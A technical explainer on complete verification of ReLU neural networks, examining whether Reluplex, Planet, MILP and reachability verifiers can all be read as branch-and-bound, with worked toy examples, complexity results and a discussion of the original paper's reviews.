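# Are SMT, MILP and reachability verifiers for neural networks all forms of branch-and-bound?

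## What must a complete neural network verifier decide, and with which tools?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given region. Such a proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample. The properties to be proved are fairly modest. One might require that a slight change to a picture not change its label, or that a network advising a pilot never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) starts from the difficulty that nobody can write down in formulas what makes a picture a picture of a dog.

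Researchers built exact verifiers from older techniques. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, started from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solving, which automatically checks logical formulas that contain arithmetic. Other groups used mixed-integer programming solvers from operations research, and others propagated whole sets of inputs through the network layer by layer. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, argued that several of these verifiers are special cases of branch-and-bound, an algorithm that splits a problem into parts and discards every part that a bound shows to contain no violation. Whether they are right depends on the details of the older techniques.

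### The question in canonical form

A verification question consists of a network, an input region and a property. The networks here are ReLU networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and (except at the output) applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each result. The input region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input. The property is a linear inequality on the outputs, or several such inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

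A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region for which the property fails. Finding one disproves the property. If the property is true, the verifier must prove that no counterexample exists, because a search can fail to find one that does.

Bunel and colleagues reduce all such questions to one form. For a property c·y > t, where y is the vector of outputs, c a vector of weights and t a threshold, they append a linear layer that computes the single output c·y − t. The property holds exactly when the minimum of that output over the input region is positive. Several inequalities joined by "and" are encoded as the minimum of several such outputs, and those joined by "or" as the maximum. Both need only a few extra ReLUs, because max(u, v) = max(u − v, 0) + v; Bollig draws this as a network with three ReLUs. An image classifier is robust if the right label's score beats every other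 label's score throughout the input region, so its robustness can also be decided from the sign of a single minimum.

A counterexample is then a solution to a system of constraints: the inputs lie within their limits, every weighted sum has its correct value, every ReLU's output equals max(z, 0) for its input z, and the final output is at most 0. All of these constraints are linear except the ReLU equations.

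A verifier is complete if it eventually gives the right answer for every property of this kind, true or false. An incomplete verifier proves some of the true properties and otherwise returns no verdict. This definition of completeness assumes exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) cites work by Jia and Rinard in which networks verified over the reals were not robust at the level of bits.

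### A network small enough to solve by hand

Bunel and colleagues use a toy network that will serve throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)

y = −a − b

The task is to prove y > −5. In canonical form, the output would be y + 5 and we would check whether its minimum is positive, but it is easier to keep y as the output and check whether its minimum exceeds −5.

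Each ReLU has two phases. It is active when its input is at least 0, and then its output equals its input. It is inactive when its input is at most 0, and then its output is 0. (At exactly 0 both descriptions apply and agree.) Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is an ordinary linear function on the part of the input region where those phases occur. Two ReLUs give four combinations:

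| Phase of a | Phase of b | Where this occurs | y there | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −(x1 + x2) | −4, at (2, 2) |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −4, at (−2, −2) |
| active | active | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true minimum is −4, so the property holds with a margin of 1. The identity a + b = |x1 + x2| gives a shortcut, but a verifier has no general way to detect such identities.

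### Why the problem is hard

A ReLU is unstable if the known bounds on its input allow both phases. With n unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^n phase patterns, and each pattern leaves a linear problem like a row of the table. Katz and colleagues worked with 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so if all 300 are unstable, there are up to roughly 2 × 10^90 patterns.

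Most of those patterns never occur, just as two rows of the table cover only a line. For a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) takes this bound as its baseline. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of fifty neurons, so the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51, ignoring constant factors. That is some forty orders of magnitude smaller than the number of patterns, but still far too many pieces to enumerate.

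The difficulty comes from the problem itself, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three terms each, into a ReLU network. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each clause becomes the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), where the q's are the clause's terms, and the output constraint requires all the clause values to be 1.

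The conclusion is right, but the published proof has gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) sets out to repair. One gap is that the original construction fails to exclude all inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires the result to be between 0 and ε, but x = 1/2 gives 0, which passes. Setting every input to 1/2 then makes every clause come out as 1, even when the original formula is unsatisfiable.

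The other gap matters more for how verifiers work. Katz and colleagues guess the counterexample and check it, but they don't show that its coordinates can be written in a polynomial number of bits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of each ReLU. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. Only the phases need to be guessed, so for any fixed number of ReLUs the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. When the number of ReLUs is unlimited, they show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

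A small input dimension does not make verification much easier either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that the search for a counterexample stays NP-complete with one input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer, provided that the network may be deep. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete in the same setting. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known proof format for true properties stays short in all cases.

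Froese and colleagues add that enumerating the linear pieces by brute force is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT takes exponential time). Under that assumption, every verifier takes exponential time on some networks. Verifiers differ in how they perform on particular networks and properties, which may be much easier than the worst case. For example, Katz and colleagues could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in their experiments.

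### The tools

Solving a linear program means finding real numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, often while minimising a linear expression. If no such numbers exist, the program is infeasible, and a simple way to prove this is to add multiples of the constraints to get a contradiction. For example, in the first row of the table, y = −(x1 + x2), so requiring y ≤ −5 means x1 + x2 must be at least 5. But x1 ≤ 2 and x2 ≤ 2 add up to x1 + x2 ≤ 4. Most solvers use the simplex method, which Reluplex extends.

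A relaxation replaces hard constraints with easier ones that every true behaviour of the network also satisfies. For example, we could drop the equation for a and keep only 0 ≤ a ≤ 4. If the easier system has no solution with y ≤ −5, then the network has no counterexample. If it has such a solution, the network might still have no counterexample, because the solution may combine values that the network never produces together.

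Interval arithmetic takes about the least computation of any relaxation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity in the network, one operation at a time. In the toy network, x1 + x2 lies between −4 and 4, and so does −x1 − x2. Both a and b therefore lie between 0 and 4, which puts y between −8 and 0. The property holds, because the true minimum is −4 and the property requires only a lower bound of −5, but a bound of −8 cannot prove it. For y to reach −8, the same input would have to give x1 + x2 = 4 to maximize a and x1 + x2 = −4 to maximize b, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds a and b separately.

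Intervals are useful even when they fail in this way, because they show which ReLUs are stable. If the input region is reduced to values between 0 and 2, the input of a can no longer be negative and the input of b can no longer be positive. Both phases are then known, so no case split is needed, and interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum there, −4.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some variables may take only whole-number values. One extra variable δ, equal to 0 or 1, describes an unstable ReLU exactly. Write s for x1 + x2, which lies between −4 and 4. The constraints for a are:

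a ≥ 0, a ≥ s, a ≤ 4δ, a ≤ s + 4(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces a = 0 and s ≤ 0, which is the inactive phase, and setting δ = 1 forces a = s, which is the active phase. This is called the big-M encoding, after its large constants (here the two 4s). It needs finite bounds on the input of every ReLU, and Sälzer and Lange note that these are guaranteed only if the input region is bounded. Deciding whether a MILP has a solution is also NP-complete, so the translation removes none of the difficulty, but it lets a verifier use mature off-the-shelf solvers.

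SAT solvers work only with true-or-false variables. Their input is a list of clauses that must all hold, each joining variables or negated variables by "or". If all terms of a clause but one are false, the remaining one must be true. Solvers apply this rule, called unit propagation, until it yields nothing new. Then they guess a value for some variable and propagate again. If they reach a contradiction, they backtrack, undoing the guess and trying the opposite value. Albarghouthi gives the example (p or r), (not p or q), (not q or not r). If the solver guesses that p is true, the second clause forces q to be true and the third forces r to be false, which satisfies the formula after one guess. This procedure is called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Modern solvers also learn new clauses from contradictions, which is important for Planet, another SMT-based verifier.

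### DPLL(T): a SAT solver with an arithmetic assistant

A SAT solver alone cannot tell whether inequalities are compatible. If p stands for "x ≤ 0" and q for "x ≥ 10", it will find "p and q" satisfiable, although no number x satisfies both inequalities. DPLL(T), the standard architecture of SMT solvers, therefore combines a SAT solver with a theory solver (T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic). The SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination of values. The theory solver then checks whether the corresponding inequalities can all hold at once. If they can, the formula has a solution. Otherwise, DPLL(T) adds a clause that forbids the combination, and the SAT solver tries again.

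On the toy network, let p mean "a is active" and q mean "b is active", with the inactive phase as the negation, and let the theory solver hold the remaining constraints, including y ≤ −5. A run could go like this:

1. The SAT solver proposes p and q both true. Then y = 0, the linear program is infeasible, and the solver records the clause (not p or not q).
2. It keeps p true, and unit propagation on the new clause makes q false. Now y = −(x1 + x2) would have to be −5 or less, which is the impossible sum from before. The new clause is (not p or q).
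3. With p true, the two clauses contradict each other, so the solver backtracks to p false and guesses q true. This is the second row of the table, equally infeasible, and gives (p or not q).
4. Only p and q both false remains. Again y = 0, and the last clause is (p or q).

No assignment satisfies all four clauses. There is no counterexample, and the property y > −5 is finally proved.

The run took four linear programs, one for each row of the table, so the SAT solver saved no work over enumerating the rows by hand. This is partly because each clause in this basic version, which follows Albarghouthi's textbook presentation, rules out only the exact combination that failed. Katz and colleagues report that on real networks too, a general SMT solver that receives each ReLU as a plain choice between two cases can end up working through the 2^n cases in practice as well as in theory. They considered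 the approach practical only for very small networks, and they report that the dedicated tools of the time had handled little more than a single hidden layer of ten to twenty nodes.

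## What does it mean to call all these verifiers branch-and-bound?

The claim that Reluplex, Planet and the other verifiers are special cases of branch-and-bound refers to Algorithm 1 in the paper by Bunel and colleagues. They trace the method to a 1960 article by Land and Doig. Their contribution was to apply it to piecewise linear networks and to describe existing verifiers in its terms.

### The algorithm, line by line

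Algorithm 1 computes the minimum of a network's output over the input region. It keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on the output there, and two global numbers. The global upper bound is the smallest output that the search has seen at an actual input, and it starts at infinity. The global lower bound is a value that the true minimum cannot fall below, and it starts at minus infinity. At the outset the list holds only the original problem. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

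1. Take a subproblem off the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it, either by cutting its input region or by fixing an unstable ReLU to each of its two phases.
3. For each part, compute an upper and a lower bound on the minimum output there. Running the network on any input in the part gives a valid upper bound. The lower bound usually comes from a relaxation.
4. If the part's upper bound is below the global one, it becomes the new global upper bound. Delete every open subproblem whose lower bound lies above it.
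5. Put the part on the list if its lower bound is below the global upper bound. Otherwise drop it, because it cannot contain a smaller output than the best one so far.
6. Once all parts are done, set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list.

The loop ends when the gap between the two global bounds is no larger than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose we run this on the toy network. We use interval arithmetic for the lower bounds and the output at the centre of each part for the upper bounds. At each step we take the subproblem with the smallest lower bound and cut it through the middle of its longest side. Interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −8 for the whole box. Cutting at x1 = 0 leaves a half where x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 4, so a is at most 4, b is at most 2, and y is at least −6. The other half is a mirror image with the same bound. The next two rounds cut both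 halves at x2 = 0. In the quarter where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, b is 0 and y is at least −4. In the quarter where x1 is positive and x2 is negative, a and b are each at most 2, so y is again at least −4. The other two quarters are mirror images of these, so they have the same bound.

After three rounds the global lower bound is therefore −4, which is enough to prove that y > −5. The lowest value at any centre is y = −2, at (1, 1) and its mirror image, so the minimum lies between −4 and −2. The algorithm would continue until these two bounds met. If we had also evaluated the corner (2, 2), where y = −4, they would already have met and the algorithm could have stopped.

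### From a minimum to a yes or no

Verification needs only the sign of the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues start the global upper bound at 0 instead of infinity. In canonical form, the toy network's output is y + 5. The two halves have lower bounds of −1 and stay on the list, while the four quarters have lower bounds of 1 and are removed. This empties the list, so the property holds. If the search found an input with a negative output, that input would be a counterexample and the search could stop.

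The verifier can also test a part without computing its lower bound. It adds the constraint "output at most 0" to the relaxation, drops the part if no solution remains, and otherwise splits it further. This is equivalent to checking whether the lower bound is above 0, because a relaxation's minimum is above 0 exactly when it has no solution with output at or below 0. Reluplex counts as branch-and-bound only because of this equivalence, since it decides whether constraints are satisfiable and doesn't minimise the output.

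(The borderline case needs some care. An output of exactly 0 violates the strict inequality y > −5, yet the pseudocode drops a part whose lower bound equals 0. A verifier for strict inequalities should drop only parts with a lower bound above 0.)

### How the authors read existing verifiers

Algorithm 1 leaves three things open: which subproblem to take next (the search order), how to split it (the branching rule) and how to bound the parts (the bounding). Bounding has two sides, because lower bounds come from relaxations while upper bounds come from trying inputs, which in the yes-or-no version amounts to a search for counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues describe each verifier by its choices:

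| Verifier | Relaxation | What it splits | Search order | Counterexample search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | Each unstable ReLU's output is at least 0, at least its input, and at most the input's upper bound | ReLU phases, starting with ReLUs that needed frequent repair | Left to the SMT core, with no known priority | Repairs violated ReLUs one at a time |
| Planet | Triangle relaxation | ReLU phases, with no heuristic for choosing among them | None; works through what remains | None; finds a solution only once every phase is fixed |
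| MILP | Big-M encoding with fractional δ | The 0/1 variable δ of an unstable ReLU | Left to the solver | Left to the solver |
| ReluVal | Symbolic intervals, whose ends are linear expressions in the inputs | The input region, along a dimension chosen by gradients | None; enumerates | Not described |
| Neurify | Linear program | ReLU phases, chosen by gradients | None; enumerates | Not described |

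This is Bunel and colleagues' reading of other people's software, and it covers some verifiers in more detail than others. Reluplex and Planet each get a subsection, while ReluVal and Neurify share a paragraph. There is no walkthrough for MILP. Bunel and colleagues begin with the big-M encoding, ask how much a purpose-built solver could gain over a generic one, and then build their own. The MILP row combines their encoding with an appendix on its relaxation.

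That appendix links two of the rows. In the toy network, the ReLU a has input s = x1 + x2, which lies between −4 and 4. The encoding requires a ≤ 4δ and a ≤ s + 4(1 − δ), where we let δ be any number from 0 to 1. The first limit rises with δ and the second falls, so a can be largest where they are equal, at δ = (s + 4)/8. This gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2. Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ s, this bound forms the triangle relaxation that Planet uses.

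Under Planet's triangle relaxation, a is at most (s + 4)/2 and b is at most (4 − s)/2. These limits add to 4, so y is at least −4, which proves the property without splitting. (The paper reports a refined lower bound of −3 for Planet on this example, which must be an error, since y can equal −4.) The relaxation listed for Reluplex in the table allows a = b = 4 when s = 0, which gives y = −8, so it can't prove the property without splitting. On this account, Planet needs fewer splits here simply because its relaxation is tighter.

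### A formal claim and an explanatory claim

Bunel and colleagues write that their family of branch-and-bound algorithms "contains previous verification methods as special cases". They also use the framework to diagnose why some verifiers are slow. These are separate claims that have to be judged on different evidence.

The formal claim is that every run of a given verifier can be replayed as a run of Algorithm 1. For a true property, such a run produces a tree in which every inner node is a split and every leaf is a subproblem whose relaxation has no solution. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) describe proofs of this shape in *PICID*, and Marabou, a verifier that grew out of Reluplex, can produce them. Each branching point is a choice between the two phases of a ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. A single run would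 refute the formal claim for a given verifier if the verifier discarded a subproblem for a reason that could not come from a bound on that subproblem.

The test is meaningful only if we limit what counts as bounding. Otherwise, the bounding function could itself be a complete verifier, Algorithm 1 could settle the whole problem by calling it once, and every complete verifier would count as branch-and-bound. Bunel and colleagues say that lower bounds usually come from convex relaxations, but their definition doesn't require this. A stricter reading, in which bounding means solving a relaxation of the subproblem, excludes the trivial case and makes the formal claim falsifiable.

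The explanatory claim is that verifiers differ in performance mainly because of their bounding method, branching rule and search order. The best evidence comes from changing one of these while keeping everything else fixed, as Bunel and colleagues did in some of their experiments. It would count against the claim if two verifiers matched on all three and still had very different running times, or if a change elsewhere, such as in the linear programming code or the information the solver stores, affected performance as much as a better relaxation.

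Either claim could hold without the other. A verifier might follow Algorithm 1 exactly but be fast because of a good linear programming library. Another might depart from Algorithm 1 in a step that runs so rarely that it hardly affects the running time.

### What one branch can tell another

In Algorithm 1, the bounding functions receive only the network and one subproblem, so their results cannot depend on what happened in another branch. Branches influence each other only through the global bounds. For example, a low output in one branch can let the algorithm discard a subproblem in another. In the yes-or-no version, the global upper bound stays at 0 until a counterexample ends the search, so when the property is true, no branch affects another.

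Unlike Algorithm 1, SMT solvers can store a clause learned from one contradiction and reuse it elsewhere in the search. In the DPLL(T) run on the toy network, the first failure produced a clause that forbids a and b from both being active, and this clause fixed the phase of b in the next attempt. On a larger network, a solver might fix thirty phases before reaching a contradiction that depends on only two of them. A clause that forbids those two phases together holds throughout the search tree, so it can rule out parts the solver has not yet visited without computing bounds for them.

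Bunel and colleagues end their account of Planet by noting that both Planet and Reluplex use conflict analysis "to discover combinations of splits that cannot lead to satisfiable assignments", which allows further pruning. But they don't include conflict analysis among the three parts by which they compare verifiers.

Adding each learned clause to every open subproblem might repair the formal claim, but the result would be branch-and-bound with a fourth part. The clause removes no counterexamples, so the subproblems still cover all of them, and bounding again depends only on the subproblem. However, Algorithm 1 only deletes or splits open subproblems, so it has no step for adding clauses, and a linear relaxation can't directly use a condition of the form "this phase or that one". The explanatory claim would then depend on how much the fourth part contributes to verification.

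### What the reviewers thought

The work first appeared in November 2017 as a comparative study and became *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018) by the NeurIPS conference in December 2018. The conference published the paper's three reviews.

One reviewer, who was "somewhat lukewarm" overall, found it useful to see existing methods, though only two of them, in a common frame, because this showed how they relate and which other choices one might explore. The reviewer called the technical novelty "somewhat limited" because Algorithm 1 is standard in discrete optimisation, and doubted whether Reluplex fitted the frame naturally, since it looked more like local search.

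Another reviewer liked the reframing but thought the paper had not made enough of it. The reviewer asked why it tested so few branching heuristics when decades of work on branch-and-bound had produced many, and the open-source solver SCIP already included a wide range of them. The remaining reviewer was the most enthusiastic and wrote that the framework could convert any verifier based on SMT or MIP. That claim goes well beyond the paper's two detailed examples, Reluplex and Planet.

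In the 2020 journal version, Bunel and colleagues added convolutional test networks, the toy example and a heuristic for choosing which ReLU to split. The discussion of conflict analysis remained a single sentence.

### Other ways to divide the field

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) classifies verifiers by three basic activities. Reachability methods compute the set of possible outputs layer by layer. Optimisation methods treat the network as a constraint and look for a violation of the property. Search methods explore cases, usually in combination with reachability or optimisation. The survey divides optimisation into primal and dual forms, and search by which of the other two methods it is combined with, giving five categories in total. ReluVal and Neurify fall under search and reachability, Reluplex and Planet under search and optimisation,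 and MIPVerify under primal optimisation.

Most of this is compatible with the unified view. "Search" roughly corresponds to branching, and the word paired with it indicates where the bounds come from. Liu and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, even say that Bunel's branch-and-bound verifier "can serve as a unified framework" for methods such as Reluplex and Planet, although they list it as a separate verifier alongside those two.

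The two schemes treat MIPVerify differently. Liu and colleagues put it in a category without search, because it writes down a mixed-integer program and hands it to a solver, and any search happens inside the solver. They thus classify a verifier by what its own code does, whereas the unified view must also count what happens in the software it calls. A smaller difference is that Bunel and colleagues say Neurify gets its bounds from a linear programming solver, while the survey emphasises a symbolic linear relaxation that is tighter than ReluVal's.

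Recent papers use "branch-and-bound" (BaB) in both a broad and a narrow sense. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it broadly, crediting Bunel and colleagues with the unified view and stating that current SMT-based solvers and GPU-based tools "can be viewed as instantiations of BaB". *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses it more narrowly, describing branch-and-bound as a key technique, used in various verifiers, that alternates bound tightening with case splitting.

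In the narrow sense, branch-and-bound is an alternative to SMT and MILP. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) contrasts exact encodings, which go to an SMT or optimisation solver and scale badly, with branch-and-bound, which it describes as the state of the art. There, branch-and-bound means running a fast approximate verifier and splitting the problem whenever the verifier raises a false alarm. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) likewise describes MIPVerify as a computationally light bounding method refined by MILP, and uses the name branch-and-bound only for tools such as β-CROWN, which combine fast bound propagation with their own splitting loop.

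*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes Reluplex as an SMT-based approach and then says that the community "has largely converged" on branch-and-bound. This must refer to the narrow design, because convergence implies that some earlier verifiers did something else, and in the broad sense they were already doing branch-and-bound. The popularity of the narrow design is no evidence for the formal claim about Reluplex or Planet, and a passing remark that SMT solvers are instances of branch-and-bound is not much evidence either.

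Researchers from the SMT side describe the same field in terms of DPLL(T). Isac and colleagues treat verification as an SMT problem with linear real arithmetic as its only theory. They complain that most modern verifiers don't respect DPLL(T)'s division of labour, and either mix logical and arithmetic reasoning completely or separate them so strictly that very little information flows between them. In their own verifier, PICID, the SAT solver CaDiCaL searches over phases and Marabou does the arithmetic. When CaDiCaL queries the Marabou side for the next phase to try, PICID chooses it by combining a standard SAT heuristic with Marabou's own. CaDiCaL also notifies Marabou whenever it fixes a phase or backtracks. Marabou returns any further phases that follow, and when it reaches a contradiction, it returns a clause that explains it.

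This description is less natural for a verifier like ReluVal, which splits the input region, because every new cut would need a new variable, while ReLU phases give a SAT solver a fixed list of true-or-false variables. For verifiers that split on phases, the DPLL(T) view emphasizes the exchange of information, and Algorithm 1 then looks like a solver that doesn't record why each branch failed.

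## Does Reluplex fit, given that it repairs assignments by simplex pivoting?

Reluplex gives every variable in the network a value and then corrects these values, a few at a time, until they agree with one another. Algorithm 1 has no step like this, but Bunel and colleagues still count Reluplex as branch-and-bound because they treat the corrections as a search for a counterexample. When the corrections fail, Reluplex branches by splitting a ReLU into its two phases. This reading is easy to accept when a counterexample exists, but harder when the property is true, because the corrections then have no counterexample to find and might still affect the proof.

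### Simplex as a repair procedure

The simplex method first separates each linear constraint into an equation and a bound. For example, x + y ≥ 2 becomes the equation s = x + y, with a new variable s, and the bound s ≥ 2. Every variable is either dependent or independent (called basic or non-basic in textbooks). The tableau contains one equation for each dependent variable, expressing that variable in terms of the independent ones. The method's state consists of the tableau, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, either of which may be infinite, and an assignment of values to the variables. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations but usually not all the bounds.

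From then on the equations always hold, and simplex has to bring every value within its bounds. The Update rule changes an independent variable and adjusts the dependent ones to match. Simplex can't change a dependent variable directly, because its equation determines its value. When s = x + y is below its lower bound of 2, for example, simplex picks an independent variable in that equation that can still increase, such as x, and pivots. It rewrites the equation as x = s − y and substitutes s − y for x in all the other equations. Now s is independent, and Update can raise it to 2. This also changes x, which may leave its own bounds and need correcting in turn, a process Albarghouthi compares to a game of Whac-A-Mole.

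A pivot by itself changes no values and no solutions. It only rewrites the equations.

The procedure stops with a solution when every value is within its bounds. It also stops when a dependent variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, because then no solution exists. For instance, s = x + y cannot reach 5 when x and y are both at their upper bound of 2, which is the contradiction that closed two branches of the toy network earlier. Simplex is guaranteed to stop if it always chooses the first eligible variable in a fixed order (Bland's rule).

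### The rules for ReLUs

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and add a list of these pairs to the simplex state. The pairs may disagree for a while, just as values may be out of bounds for a while. Reluplex keeps the simplex rules and adds these:

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The output is at least 0 but doesn't match the input, and the input is independent | Sets the input equal to the output |
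| Update_f | The output doesn't match the input, and the output is independent | Sets the output to max(input, 0) |
| PivotForRelu | A variable of the pair is dependent | Exchanges it with an independent variable, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | The bounds on the input allow both signs | Creates two branches, one with input ≤ 0 and one with input ≥ 0 |
| ReluSuccess | All bounds hold and all pairs agree | Reports a solution |

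The rules don't prescribe an order. One could apply ReluSplit until no unstable ReLU is left and solve a linear program for each combination, which is the naive enumeration of up to 2^n cases for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues' implementation corrects all out-of-bounds values before it repairs a ReLU whose assigned input and output are inconsistent. It counts the repairs and pivots for each input-output pair and splits the ReLU when the count reaches 5, a threshold they chose by experiment.

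### A solution without a split

The paper's own example has one input x, two ReLUs p and q, and one output z. The input of p is x, the input of q is −x, and z is the sum of the two ReLU outputs. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes z between 0.5 and 1. (Katz and colleagues say that z always equals x. Their equations actually give z = |x|, but this makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1.)

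Reluplex introduces three helper variables whose bounds force them to be 0:

e1 = p_in − x

e2 = q_in + x

e3 = z − p_out − q_out

The run then proceeds as follows:

| Step | x | p_in | p_out | q_in | q_out | z | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z is below 0.5 |
| Update z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot e3 with p_out, set e3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p's output doesn't match its input |
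| Update_b on p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e1 = 0.5 |
| Pivot e1 with x, set e1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e2 = 0.5 |
| Pivot e2 with q_in, set e2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex finds the solution x = 0.5 after three pivots and one ReLU repair. It never fixes the phase of either ReLU in advance, so the search tree contains only the root.

This still fits the framework. A verifier may find a counterexample at the root by any method, since any real input gives a valid upper bound. As written, Algorithm 1 splits the original problem before it computes any bounds, so it could not stop at the root. Adding an initial bounding step fixes this.

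### The tree inside the calculus

For true properties, the best argument for the fit is in the appendix where Katz and colleagues prove their rules correct. They represent each run as a tree of states, in which a state's children are the results of applying one rule to it. ReluSplit is the only rule that produces two children. A proof that no solution exists is a tree in which every leaf is a failure. If we merge each chain of single children into one node, we get the kind of tree that Algorithm 1 builds when it splits on ReLU phases.

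In the toy network, Reluplex's relaxation allows y = −8 at the root, so Reluplex must split to prove y > −5. Suppose it splits on a. In the inactive branch, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y is at least −4 and the branch closes. In the active branch, x1 + x2 is at least 0, so the input of b is at most 0. If Reluplex derives this bound, b is inactive, y is again at least −4, and the proof is complete with three nodes.

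If Reluplex doesn't derive the bound, the relaxation of the active branch still allows a = 4 and b = 4, so it has to split on b as well. Both new branches close, which makes five nodes in total.

### Which relaxation Reluplex uses

Bunel and colleagues say that Reluplex constrains each ReLU's output to be at least 0, at least the input, and at most the input's upper bound. The calculus that Katz and colleagues published contains only the first constraint. Its initial state leaves the hidden layers' variables unbounded, except that ReLU outputs cannot be negative. Albarghouthi's textbook version also adds only this bound.

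The constraint "output at least input" makes no difference on the toy network, because a = b = 4 satisfies it when x1 + x2 = 0. It can matter elsewhere, for example when bounding ReLU(x) − x for x between −1 and 2. The minimum is 0, and the relaxation with the constraint gives exactly that bound. Without the constraint, the relaxation allows an output of 0 at x = 2, which gives a value of −2, so a verifier would have to split even to prove that the quantity stays above −1.

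The upper limit on the output has a larger effect. Katz and colleagues give rules for deriving new bounds from the equations in the tableau, but none of these rules derives an upper bound on a ReLU's output from the upper bound on its input. With only the printed rules, a and b would have no upper limit at the root, and the relaxation would give no lower limit on y. The bound of −8 depends on the upper limit that Bunel and colleagues include. The printed ReluSplit rule changes only the bound on the ReLU's input, but the completeness proof also requires the matching linear equation for the output to hold after the split.

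These differences mean that Bunel and colleagues' description needs correcting, but they don't affect the formal claim, because Algorithm 1 works with any valid relaxation. A looser one only leads to more splits.

### The local-search objection

One reviewer of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* pointed out that local search solvers also keep a complete assignment and change it to satisfy more and more constraints. Researchers in discrete optimisation regard such solvers as a separate class from branch-and-bound. Local search can find a solution quickly, but on its own it usually can't prove that none exists.

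The toy network has no counterexample, and Reluplex's repairs on it can lead back to the same assignment. Bunel and colleagues work through the first steps and arrive at x1 = x2 = −2, a = 1, b = 4 and y = −5. All the linear constraints hold and b is correct, but a should be 0 because its input is −4. If Reluplex repairs a by setting it to 0, y becomes −4, which violates y ≤ −5. Since b is already at its limit of 4, simplex can only restore y by raising a back to 1.

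Only a split can end this loop, whichever repairs Reluplex chooses. Repairs can't find a counterexample because none exists, and simplex can't report infeasibility because the relaxed constraints have a solution. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) describes the same weakness in general terms. A repair may violate the linear relaxation, and the procedure can then cycle between repairs and the linear solver until it branches.

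The reviewer was therefore right about what happens within a node. But the tree of splits, not the repairs, proves true properties. Bunel and colleagues can reasonably call the repairs an upper-bound search, though it produces no upper bound until it succeeds, because the intermediate assignments are not real runs of the network and their values of y are not bounds.

The same is true of an optional technique that Katz and colleagues describe in their appendix. If the input of a ReLU can be at most slightly negative, Reluplex may raise its lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds is genuine, but if it finds none, the original problem may still have one. The technique can therefore speed up the search for counterexamples, but it cannot close a branch.

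### Dependence on history

The repairs indirectly influence the proof of a true property, partly because Reluplex counts them and splits a ReLU after repairing it five times. Its choice of split therefore depends on the earlier search, whereas the splitting function in Algorithm 1 receives only a subproblem.

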